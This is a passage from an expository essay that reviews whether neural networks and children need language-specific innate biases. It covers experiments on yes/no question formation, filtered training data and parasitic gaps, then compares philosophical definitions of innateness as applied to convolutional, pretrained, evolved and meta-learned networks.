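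We can still ask which changes to the learner or the data affect the outcome, and how specific a bias the learner needs. Learner 1 might succeed because it prefers simple rules, which would help it with many kinds of data, or because it has a preference that helps only with one construction in English. Linguists have argued for decades about how specific the bias must be, mostly over one example.

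### How children learn to ask yes/no questions

English speakers can turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does" or "can", to the front. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" This is easy when there is only one auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues give a harder case, "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", for which two rules give different results:

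- **Move the main verb's auxiliary:** "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"
- **Move the first auxiliary:** "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

The first rule, which is correct, is hierarchical. To apply it, a speaker has to recognise that "that don't dance" is part of the subject, and therefore that "do" belongs to the main verb. The second rule is linear because it uses only word order. Both rules give the same answer for simple questions.

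Chomsky used this example for his poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which Yang and colleagues set out in steps. Applied to questions, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A child has to settle on one rule from among several possible ones.
2. What the child hears is not enough to rule out most of the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. A learner with only general-purpose abilities could not be expected to do so.
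5. Children must therefore have a built-in bias that is specific to language.

The second premise depends on how rare the decisive sentences are. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, but even that share may not be negligible. At about 11 million words a year and seven words a sentence, a child hears around 1.5 million sentences a year, so 0.1% would be about 1,500, or four a day. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz have argued that children do hear enough of these sentences. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts how defenders of the argument answered that yes/no questions were only meant to explain it to the general public. If so, showing that children hear the decisive questions would not defeat the argument for other constructions.

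The third premise is fairly secure, though children need some time. In a 1987 experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, children aged about 3 to 4½ formed 38% of such questions correctly, and those aged about 4½ to 6 formed 80% correctly. The younger children's errors don't seem to come from the first-auxiliary rule.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) defends the argument and describes it as following from the basic problem of generalizing from experience. But that problem shows only that children have some bias, and Goodman's emerald example shows that every learner does. To conclude that the bias is specific to language, we also need a reason to think that no general bias would be enough.

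### A learner that prefers short grammars

The psychologists Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier challenged the fourth premise in *The Learnability of Abstract Syntactic Principles* (2011). They compared linear and hierarchical grammars on a collection of speech to a child, using Bayes' rule to score each grammar G on the data D:

log P(G | D) = log P(G) + log P(D | G) + a constant.

The first term on the right favors short grammars, with no built-in preference for hierarchical grammars over linear ones. The second term favors grammars that predict the child's input closely without also allowing many sentences that nobody says.

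On a varied enough set of sentences, a hierarchical grammar got the best score because it can reuse its parts. Suppose English had 12 patterns for noun phrases, such as "the dog", "the dog by the tree" and "the dog that barks", and each could serve as subject or object. A hierarchical grammar could list the 12 patterns once and use them in both positions, while a linear grammar, which treats a sentence as a chain of words, would need to list them twice. The more positions and patterns there are, the more repetition the hierarchical grammar avoids.

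The winning grammar could also handle the disputed kind of question, although the speech it was based on contained no such questions. Ordinary sentences served as indirect evidence about them, but only because the learner preferred short grammars, a bias that isn't specific to language.

Perfors and colleagues showed that a learner able to represent hierarchical grammars doesn't need to be told to prefer them. They didn't show that a child could discover hierarchy from nothing, because they gave their learner both kinds of grammar to compare and described the sentences in terms of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. A grammar that allows the correct question also doesn't explain how a child connects that question to the matching statement.

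### What changing the network does

McCoy and colleagues tested whether neural networks would choose the main-auxiliary rule when their training data fitted both rules. They trained networks to turn statements into questions in an artificial fragment of English with 75 words. The training questions never had a relative clause (such as "that don't dance") in the subject, but the test questions did. The researchers recorded how often the network began the test questions with the main auxiliary. Otherwise, it nearly always began with the first auxiliary.

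They started with recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and small technical details made a large difference. Some of the networks had attention, a mechanism for looking back at the input that can select words by position or by content. In simple recurrent networks, selecting by content led to the main auxiliary 64% of the time, compared with 43% for selecting by position. In GRUs, another recurrent design, the effect was reversed, with 17% for content and 78% for position. So even within the learner, the effect of one part can depend on another.

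Another detail was whether the network kept its internal values within a fixed range, as GRUs do and LSTMs don't. The limit itself has nothing to do with grammar, but removing it from a GRU lowered the score from 78% to 54%, and adding it to an LSTM raised the score from 5% to 43%. The researchers suspect that unlimited values make it easier to count words, and so to use a rule based on position.

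McCoy and colleagues tested how general these preferences were with a second task. The networks had to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the verb could agree with the subject ("zebra") or the nearest noun ("yaks"). Every recurrent network made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including those that had preferred the main auxiliary in the first task, so that earlier preference wasn't a general preference for hierarchy.

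Only tree-structured networks chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks. These networks combine words into phrases by following a parse (a grammatical analysis) that the researchers supply for each sentence. To separate the effect of the network's structure from that of the parse, the researchers also gave a GRU the correct parse as brackets in the text, and gave tree-structured networks the same uninformative branching pattern for every sentence. The table gives the median share of hierarchical answers across 100 networks.

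| | Questions, no correct parse | Questions, correct parse | Tense, no correct parse | Tense, correct parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Tree-structured network | 5% | 99% | 7% | 94% |

The tense results show almost the same pattern as the invented table. The correct parse raised the tree-structured network's score by 87 points but did not improve the GRU's, so it makes no sense to ask whether the parse or the tree structure was responsible for the 94%.

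The tree-structured networks' architecture gave them a preference for hierarchical rules, but the training data could override it. When the data fitted only the first-auxiliary rule, the networks learned that rule perfectly.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that people's preference for hierarchical rules probably requires a learner that explicitly refers to hierarchical structure. Later work suggests that this conclusion was too strong. Their networks were trained on a 75-word language, which offered little indirect evidence, and all used the same kind of training objective.

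### Removing the decisive questions from natural text

In *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt describes a larger experiment with ordinary text, which he calls a language deprivation experiment. He trained 48 RoBERTa-type models, which are transformers that learn by filling in missing words. The text came from one written and one spoken source, in four amounts ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words. For half the models, he filtered out the questions that distinguish the two rules. He trained three models for each combination of source, amount and filtering condition.

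Filtering did not affect the models' general grammatical ability. It slightly lowered their accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect questions, but only for models trained on written text. Only in the best case did a model learn the main-auxiliary rule from indirect evidence alone, and Warstadt himself asks how reproducible that result is.

He also asks whether sentences that the filter missed might explain it. The filter removed 1.7% of the data, about half of which was direct evidence, and caught 99% of the direct evidence. If those are percentages of sentences, and the sentences average 20 words, about 4,400 sentences of direct evidence would remain in a billion words. Renduchintala and Bhatia found that 30 examples were enough to teach a model most of another pattern, so 4,400 could matter a great deal.

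In another experiment, Warstadt found that a preference for grammatical features can itself come from data. He took models already trained on text and gave them small classification tasks that they could solve using either a grammatical feature or a superficial one, such as sentence length. Models trained on up to a billion words mostly used the superficial features, but the preference shifted steadily towards grammar as the amount of text increased, and a model trained on about 30 billion words used each kind about half the time. We can count this preference as a bias if we consider only the classification task, because the model has it from the start, but it is learned if we include the earlier training on text.

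### How the training objective changes the evidence

Ahuja and colleagues found that both transformers and recurrent networks tend to choose the main-auxiliary rule if they have to predict every word, including those of the statement. McCoy and colleagues had scored their networks only on the output. The training objective is part of the learner, but changing it probably works by changing what the network can learn from the data. In half the examples in the usual version of the task, the network only has to copy a statement. Copying "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" requires no grammar, because all the words are in the input. Predicting each word is easier for a network that represents "newts" as the subject of "do see".

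To test this explanation, Ahuja and colleagues applied the method of Perfors and colleagues to a simple agreement task. They wrote hierarchical and linear grammars that could have produced the training sentences, and calculated which better balanced simplicity and fit. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored better, but not in a case where the linear grammar did. The same learner can therefore favour either kind of rule, depending on which one describes its data more simply.

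The networks also developed both rules rather than just one. The subnetwork described earlier for the main-auxiliary rule already got every question right when the network as a whole was right only 5% of the time, although the researchers used 100 correct questions to help find it. The subnetwork for the first-auxiliary rule remained throughout training. When the researchers added 10,000 questions that fitted only the main-auxiliary rule, they could no longer find the first-auxiliary subnetwork. In this experiment, the networks seem to have needed direct evidence mainly to keep the wrong rule from developing, because the right one had developed without it.

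The makeup of the training data matters too. Yang and colleagues list work by Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis (2025) among the studies in which data with richer sentence structure improved the result.

### Changing the learner and the data together

Most of these studies used artificial languages, or far more text than a child hears. Yang and colleagues trained models on amounts that a young child might plausibly hear, and varied both the architecture and the data. Their texts contained 10, 30 or 50 million words, about three quarters of it transcribed speech. They built a test with four parts:

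- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and similar sentences.
- **Islands:** phrases from which a speaker can't move a question word. "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is fine, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not.
- **Binding:** "The boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong.
- **Wanna:** "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

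They removed the sentences that gave direct evidence for questions and binding, then made a comparison text by putting such sentences back at their natural rate. The other two had no clear direct evidence to remove. The table gives accuracy after training on 10 million words, where guessing would score 50%. The 5-gram model predicts each word from only the previous four.

| Test | Transformer, filtered | Transformer, restored | LSTM, filtered | LSTM, restored | 5-gram, filtered | 5-gram, restored |
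|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 55.0% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 60.7% | 51.5% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 67.9% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 53.4% | 49.8% | 51.2% | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Wanna | 77.7% | 64.9% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% |

The filtered transformers scored significantly above chance on all four tests. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers can learn hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence alone, and as a challenge to the claim that innate grammar is the only possible explanation for children's success.

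The 5-gram models make that conclusion less secure. They can't represent the structure of a long sentence, yet on the filtered text they beat the transformers on questions and matched them on "wanna". A model can probably pass some of these items by noticing an odd sequence of neighbouring words. For example, one of the wrong questions contains "the boy see". The results on islands are better evidence, because there the transformers beat the 5-gram models by about 10 points, but the transformers' 52.8% on binding is barely above chance.

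Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. But we can't really say that the feature survived filtering in the case of questions, since the transformers had hardly learned it even with the direct evidence. Their scores on questions didn't improve with more text, and were only 51.9% after 100 million words. The comparison also seems noisy. Filtering changed the transformers' score by almost 13 points on the "wanna" test, for which the researchers had removed no direct evidence, but by less than 1 point on questions and binding. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing other questions made "wanna" relatively more common. But their filters removed less than 0.3% of the sentences, so chance differences between the models seem a more likely explanation.

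The choice of architecture had larger effects, which varied by test. With 50 million words of filtered text, LSTMs scored higher than transformers on islands (82.9% to 72.2%), but transformers scored higher on binding (65.1% to 55.4%). So we can't rank these architectures by how much grammar they contribute. The effect of the kind of text also varied by test. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 61.0% on questions, higher than those trained on the filtered child-scale text, but only 25.6% on "wanna", a word that rarely appears in an encyclopedia.

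Yang and colleagues then tried to improve a small transformer by adding three biases that researchers had proposed for human learners:

- **Nesting:** they first trained it briefly on sequences of matched brackets, to encourage it to look for nested structure.
- **Trees:** they trained its attention mechanism to follow the grammatical structure of each sentence.
- **Short memory:** they made it concentrate on recent words at first, and gradually relaxed this limit.

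The tree bias gave the best results on three broad tests of grammar, followed by the short memory. The gains were smaller and less even on the four disputed phenomena. The tree bias helped with questions and binding but not islands, while nesting and short memory together helped with islands. None of these biases was a general bias towards human grammar.

Two of these biases also came partly from data. The brackets are training examples, although they aren't English. The tree bias relies on a parser, a program that someone else has trained to analyse sentences. We can describe either bias as a change to the learner or as a source of extra evidence without changing the results.

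Even the better models learned less efficiently than children. On binding, transformers reached 73.1% after 100 million words, whereas children of about six reach about 90% on comparable tests. The difficulty is in learning from as little language as a child hears, not in a fixed limit of the architecture. GPT-2 reached 77.5% with the same design and much more text, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test.

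### Constructions that the models still get wrong

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, object that success on simple constructions doesn't defeat the argument if models fail on harder ones. They tested models on sentences with two gaps, places where a noun phrase would normally stand. In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", "who" is both the person John is talking to and the person his talking will annoy. The first gap, called a parasitic gap, is inside the subject, where English normally forbids one, but the second gap makes it acceptable. Filling the second gap, as in "is going to annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical.

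The researchers tested seven models, whose training texts ranged from under 9 million to about 400 billion tokens. GPT-3 preferred the correct version in 40.9% of the parasitic-gap items, and no other model did so in more than 18.1%. The researchers then used a more lenient measure, based only on whether "who" earlier in the sentence increases the model's preference for a gap. On this measure GPT-3 and another very large model did well, but GPT-2 scored below 80%, even though its training text was equivalent to about 730 years of a child's experience.

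The researchers retrained a transformer on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, with 200 artificial sentences of the relevant kind added, to test whether the learner or the data had caused the failure. On the more lenient measure, its score for parasitic gaps rose from 14.4% to 65.5%. Its score for a related construction, "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", rose from 56.7% to 97.2%. On the stricter measure, the score for parasitic gaps rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%. The researchers tentatively conclude that the original text contained too little evidence for a learner without linguistic biases, which would mean that children have such biases.

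The retraining shows that the model was not the only cause of the first failure, but it fills in only one row of the two-by-two table. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia may contain indirect evidence that a different general-purpose learner could use, even though this transformer couldn't. They also accept that nobody knows whether such networks are linguistically neutral. The retraining result comes from a single run.

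Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, replied that the test was partly at fault. It compared the probability of "you" with the probability of "soon", and "you" is far more common after a verb like "annoy". In one original item the difference was almost 19 bits, meaning the model gave "you" several hundred thousand times the probability of "soon". They wrote 33 cleaner sets of sentences and compared the probability of the same word after "who" and after "that". GPT-2 now showed the expected preference in all four comparisons. On the forgiving measure, its score rose from 68.8% on the original sentences to 87.9% on the new ones.

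A model that had learned only ordinary gaps would also pass most of these comparisons. The most relevant one tests whether the model still predicts a second gap after the first one, inside the subject. It did, but only weakly. In that position, "who" made an ordinary noun phrase about 2.5 times less likely, compared with about 19 times when there was no earlier gap. When Pistotti and colleagues applied the stricter measure to their new sentences, GPT-2 scored 51.5%, about chance.

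Their reply therefore weakens the claim that GPT-2 fails on parasitic gaps, but it doesn't show that a child-sized text is enough to learn them, because GPT-2 was trained on far more text than any child hears. A better test would train several different learners on the same child-sized text, with and without the added sentences, and score them all on the cleaner items. If every learner failed without the additions and succeeded with them, the case for the poverty of the stimulus would be much stronger. If one succeeded without the additions, researchers could ask what bias it had and whether that bias helped with anything besides language.

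## What could count as innate in a neural network

Both sides of the dispute over children's grammar ask what a child must have innately, and the same question arises in rearing studies of networks. But "innate" has no agreed meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson collected 26 definitions and rejected 18, including some that no trait would meet and some that every trait would.

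### Four definitions

The simplest definition of an innate trait is one that is present at birth. This excludes the changes of puberty, which most people would call innate even though they appear years later. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, avoid this problem by calling a trait innate to the degree that it is caused by factors inside the organism at the organism's origin. For a network, those factors roughly correspond to the learner, although the optimizer and training objective are arguably outside the network.

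Another definition, which Lorenz used in his early work, is that whatever an animal doesn't learn is innate. But everyone acquires gut bacteria without learning, and hardly anyone would call the bacteria innate. The example comes from the philosopher André Ariew, who used it against a different definition.

Ariew's own definition, in *Innateness and Canalization*, is that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalized. The term comes from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who called development canalized if it reaches the same result despite different starting conditions and disturbances along the way. Waddington compared it to a ball rolling down a valley. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball off course.

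A rearing study is a small test of canalization, because s(A, D) and s(A, R) measure the same feature in two environments. Ariew would also want to test an environment that changes during development because, as he points out, an animal might grow to the same size at any constant temperature but not if the temperature fluctuates. For a network, a researcher could do this by switching the training data halfway through a run.

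However, canalization can't separate an architectural prior from indirect generalization. A stripe detector can be stable against the removal of zebras from the training data either because the data still contain tigers or because the detector comes from the filters. The philosopher Stephen Stich noticed a similar problem with people. Everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst, but they learn it from evidence that is everywhere.

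A trait's stability also depends on which conditions change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery based on birdsong. The brown-headed cowbird's song depends less than the song sparrow's on hearing other males, but more than most sparrows' songs on courtship with females, so neither bird's song is more innate overall. Similarly, a stripe detector might still develop if zebras were removed from the training photographs, but not if every photograph were blurred.

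The philosopher Richard Samuels proposes instead that innate traits are psychologically primitive. As Khalidi (2015) summarises it, this means that psychology can't explain how someone acquired such a trait, so the explanation has to come from another science, such as biology. But if a pill made people fluent in Latin, psychology couldn't explain how the pill worked, and their Latin would hardly be innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must develop in the normal course of events.

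To apply this to a network, we could replace psychological explanations with ones that refer to what the network learned from its training examples. The condition about normal development is harder to apply. A species' history gives "normal" some meaning, but nobody can say whether photographs, patents or simulated retinal waves are a network's normal environment.

Mallon and Weinberg, in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, object that both canalization and primitiveness count too many traits as innate.

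### Applying the definitions to two networks

One test case is the way a convolutional layer's responses shift when the picture shifts. A pretrained model is a harder case. Its developers first train it on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The features it has when fine-tuning begins are innate on some definitions but not on others.

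| Definition | Shifting responses in a convolutional layer | Features of a pretrained model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | Yes | Yes, if its life starts with fine-tuning; mostly no, if it starts with random weights |
| Not learned | Yes | No |
| Stable across environments | Yes, apart from the borders of the picture | Some may survive most kinds of fine-tuning, and others may not |
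| Psychologically primitive | Yes | No, because learning from the first collection explains them |

The convolutional layer's shifting responses are innate on all four definitions. They are useful for recognising a zebra anywhere in a picture, but that ability does not meet any of the definitions, and an untrained network doesn't have it. Networks such as AlexNet also end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. If every zebra in the training data stood on the left, those layers might not recognise one on the right.

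The verdict also applies only to this architecture. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt in which fully connected networks learned small, local receptive fields like those of a convolutional network when their training data had a certain kind of local structure.

Most of the disagreement about the pretrained model comes from choosing its starting point. Someone who studies only fine-tuning can reasonably treat the pretrained weights as part of the learner, since they are fixed before the new data arrive. But those weights contain information from a huge amount of earlier data, so calling the learner's features innate would hide where they came from.

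The word "innate" can mislead in other ways too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which people read about birds and judged whether their songs were innate. People were more likely to call a song innate if the environment didn't affect it, if every member of the species sang it, or if it served a purpose. Scientists answered much as other people did. A reader who learns that an untrained network has "innate" face units might therefore assume that training can't remove them or that they help the network, but neither follows.

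### Whether networks lack evolved structure

People often say that networks, unlike animals, have no evolved structure, and there is much truth in this. An ordinary network starts with random weights that nobody has bred over generations to suit the task, whereas an animal's brain has a long history of natural selection behind it.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals depend heavily on brain structure they are born with. He reasoned that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain compressed rules for wiring them.

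By a rough estimate, the human genome is far too small to hold a full list of the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and it takes about 36 bits to specify one of them. If each neuron connects to only 1,000 others, the list would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. A rule such as "connect to nearby cells of this type" takes far less space.

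On this view, the architecture of an ordinary network is the closest thing it has to a genome. Like a genome, a convolutional layer can be specified compactly, with a few weights and a rule for copying them.

Convolutional networks became popular because they worked well on images, and Bencomo and colleagues note that the designers deliberately biased them towards data arranged in a grid. Past images therefore influenced the architecture before the researcher chose her training set, and some of those images may have shown the animals she later removes from it.

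Choosing an architecture based on earlier experiments can add only a little information to the design, though. Picking the best performer from about 1,000 architectures transfers at most about 10 bits from the test data, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. That could be enough to favour local filters, but not to describe a zebra. Designers can add more from their own knowledge, and convolutional networks partly imitate the visual cortex, but it would be hard to encode a detailed description of striped coats in a choice such as filter size.

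Pretraining carries much more information. It comes before fine-tuning much as a species' evolution comes before an individual's life, and it can make later learning far quicker. But a pretrained model keeps its learned weights, whereas evolution doesn't pass on what a parent learned. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) calls the inheritance of learned weights Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought animals inherit what their parents acquired.

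The amount of information also differs. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 110 billion bits, or 18 times the capacity of the human genome. Pretraining can therefore store facts and phrases that would not fit in a genome, and in this respect it is more like a long education than like evolution.

### Evolving a better starting point

Midler and Pan Vazquez simulated evolution without passing on learned weights. Their networks had to learn which properties belong to which things, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. In each generation, they trained 100 networks for 100 passes through the data and picked the three that performed best afterwards. The next generation inherited the weights those three had before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well, whether or not they could do anything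 before training.

After 4,000 generations, the networks were still no better at the task before training, but they needed only 148 passes to learn it, compared with 1,597 for a network that hadn't evolved. The evolved networks also learned to separate plants from animals and birds from fish at the same time, whereas ordinary networks learned the first distinction well before the second.

This complicates the test of examining an untrained network. A researcher who tested the evolved networks before training would find no sign of the ability, even though their initial weights made it much easier to learn.

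It is less clear that selection produced the improvement. The initial weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even without selection, 4,000 generations of these changes would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.63 (0.01 × √4,000), roughly ten times the original. Networks that start with very small weights often learn slowly at first, so larger weights alone might explain some of the gain, and perhaps the change in order too.

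The network that needed 1,597 passes had undergone none of these random changes. A better control would go through the same 4,000 generations with parents picked at random. If it also learned in about 150 passes, selection would have contributed little.

The simulation also used the same task throughout, so the evolved networks' ancestors had trained on exactly what their descendants had to learn. This is fine for showing that evolution can prepare a network to learn, but anyone running a rearing study on the evolved networks would have to remove the relevant examples from the ancestors' data as well.

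### Giving a network a preference for simple languages

Researchers can also put a bias into a network's initial weights through meta-learning, which adjusts those initial weights over many tasks. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wanted to give LSTMs a preference for languages with short descriptions. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

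They wrote a program that generated simple languages more often than complicated ones and drew 25,000 languages from it. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn better.

The researchers tested the finished network on 56 languages they had left out of meta-learning. The network needed about as few examples as an existing Bayesian program designed for such languages, while an LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. Pretraining a network on all 25,000 languages together worked much worse than meta-learning. In their 2023 preprint, McCoy and Griffiths explain the difference by calling pretraining a form of learning and their own method a form of learning to learn.

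In a further experiment, they generated the languages without recursion, the operation that repeats a pattern any number of times. The resulting networks needed more examples to learn languages with recursion. This resembles a rearing study on a network's ancestors, because the researchers changed the experience that shaped the starting point and kept the later training the same. Biologists can't do this to a species, although the black sticklebacks of the Olympic Peninsula are a near equivalent.

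The benefits for English were small. After training on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, the meta-trained networks had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for ordinary ones, an improvement of less than half a percent. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. The gains were larger with less training text and on some sentences with many nested phrases. The published comment *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* argues that the simulations don't show that such networks can learn English rapidly.

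Another comment, *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026), questions whether the networks acquired a preference for simplicity at all. It argues that a real prior covers many possible solutions and keeps influencing the learner throughout training, whereas meta-learning provides only one favourable starting point. McCoy and Griffiths trained the networks on each small sample of strings for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained them for longer, the networks increasingly fitted the training strings and got worse at predicting new ones.

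They also tested a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, each with at most 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. But it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 As, whereas the Bayesian program had learned a rule that works for any number.

The same experiment is also evidence that the initial weights contained something useful. After only ten training strings, with at most four As each, the network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 51 As. Those ten strings could hardly have taught it even a rough ability to count, so it must have started with some.

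Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They found that meta-training on a single formal language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, if that language favored learning a useful mechanism such as a counter. A network should need to see many languages to absorb a general preference for simplicity, so a learned counter explains the result better.

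These experiments show that people can put a bias into a network's initial weights, but not always the bias they intended. Two of the four definitions favour calling the bias innate, because it is present before the new training begins and the network doesn't learn it from the new language. Canalization counts against calling it innate, because longer training can undo its benefits, which suggests the bias may be fragile. Bencomo and colleagues also found that all the architectures they tested did very badly on tasks far from those used in meta-learning.

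### Comparing experiments on animals and networks

Warstadt (2023) gives three reasons for running language acquisition experiments on models: ethics, expense and experimental design. The design advantages are large, but the table also lists one way animal experiments are easier to interpret.

| | Animals | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Recording experience | Nobody can list everything an embryo hears or feels. | Researchers can keep every training example. |
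| Repeating a life | Twins share genes, but each grows up only once. | Researchers can train the same initial weights as often as they like. |
| Examining an individual without experience | A newborn has already developed for weeks or months, with activity in its senses and brain. | Researchers can test the network before it sees any data. |
| Explaining why a trait fits the world | Natural selection may have supplied the information. | An ordinary network has no comparable source. |

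Even with a complete record of the training data, researchers still have to find the relevant examples in it. Reading 5.6 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would take roughly 30 years without a break, so they rely on filters, which miss things. They can improve a filter and search the same data again, but nobody can go back and find out what a particular duckling heard in its egg.

Repeating an experiment helps researchers deal with chance differences. Genetically identical animals can turn out differently even in the same environment, which geneticists call developmental noise. Researchers can limit such differences between networks by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data.

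Browne explains that, in Lorenz's account, ruling out learning left natural selection as the only possible source of the information, however specific it was. Neural networks do not undergo natural selection, so ruling out learning as the source of a feature does not point to anything else that could have supplied such detailed information.

If a network with random initial weights still develops a highly specific feature after examples of it are removed from the training data, that is better evidence for indirect generalization than for an architectural prior. An architectural prior becomes more plausible as the feature becomes more general. Small filters could plausibly favour repeated edges, but they could hardly favour the exact difference between a zebra's stripes and a tiger's. If a detector for that difference still developed, the researcher should suspect that the training data still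 contained some zebras or closely related pictures.

Coincidence also deserves more attention than Lorenz gave it, because a search through a random network can find a face-selective unit even though nothing shaped it to respond to faces.

A network that has been pretrained, evolved or meta-trained has another possible source of specific information, so Lorenz's argument applies again in something like its original form. In this case, however, researchers can examine and change the source, as McCoy and Griffiths did when they removed recursion.

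### What a network's success shows about animals and children

If a network acquires a feature without direct evidence, then at least one learner can acquire it from the remaining data. Some versions of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument include the claim that no learner could do this without a particular innate bias. A single success refutes that claim, provided the network lacks the bias and its data is no more helpful than a child's.

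A network's success without a bias specific to language doesn't show that children learn in the same way, because a child might still rely on such a bias. Even closely comparable animals can reach similar results in different ways. Male cowbirds and song sparrows both end up singing their species' song, but the sparrow depends much more on hearing other males, a difference that the adult songs alone would not reveal.

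A network's failure is not decisive either, because a child may have general learning abilities that the network lacks. McCoy and Griffiths describe meta-learning as a tool for giving a network a chosen bias, and do not claim that people acquired their biases that way or store them in initial connection strengths.

Pandey and colleagues' retinal-wave experiment shows that a learner with few assumptions about vision can develop some of a newborn's visual organisation from simulated prenatal activity. But an animal's genes help build the retina that produces the waves, just as a duckling's genes help build the voice it hears in the egg. Pandey and colleagues also take the result as a sign that brains and transformers learn in common ways, though the two could reach similar results through different processes.

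A stronger test would disrupt both kinds of learner in the same way. The transformers didn't develop their visual organisation when the researchers shuffled the order of the images. If biologists could disturb the order of the waves in a developing animal while keeping the total activity the same, a similar failure would be much better evidence that the two learn alike. If the animal developed normally, its visual system would have to depend on something that the transformers didn't have.
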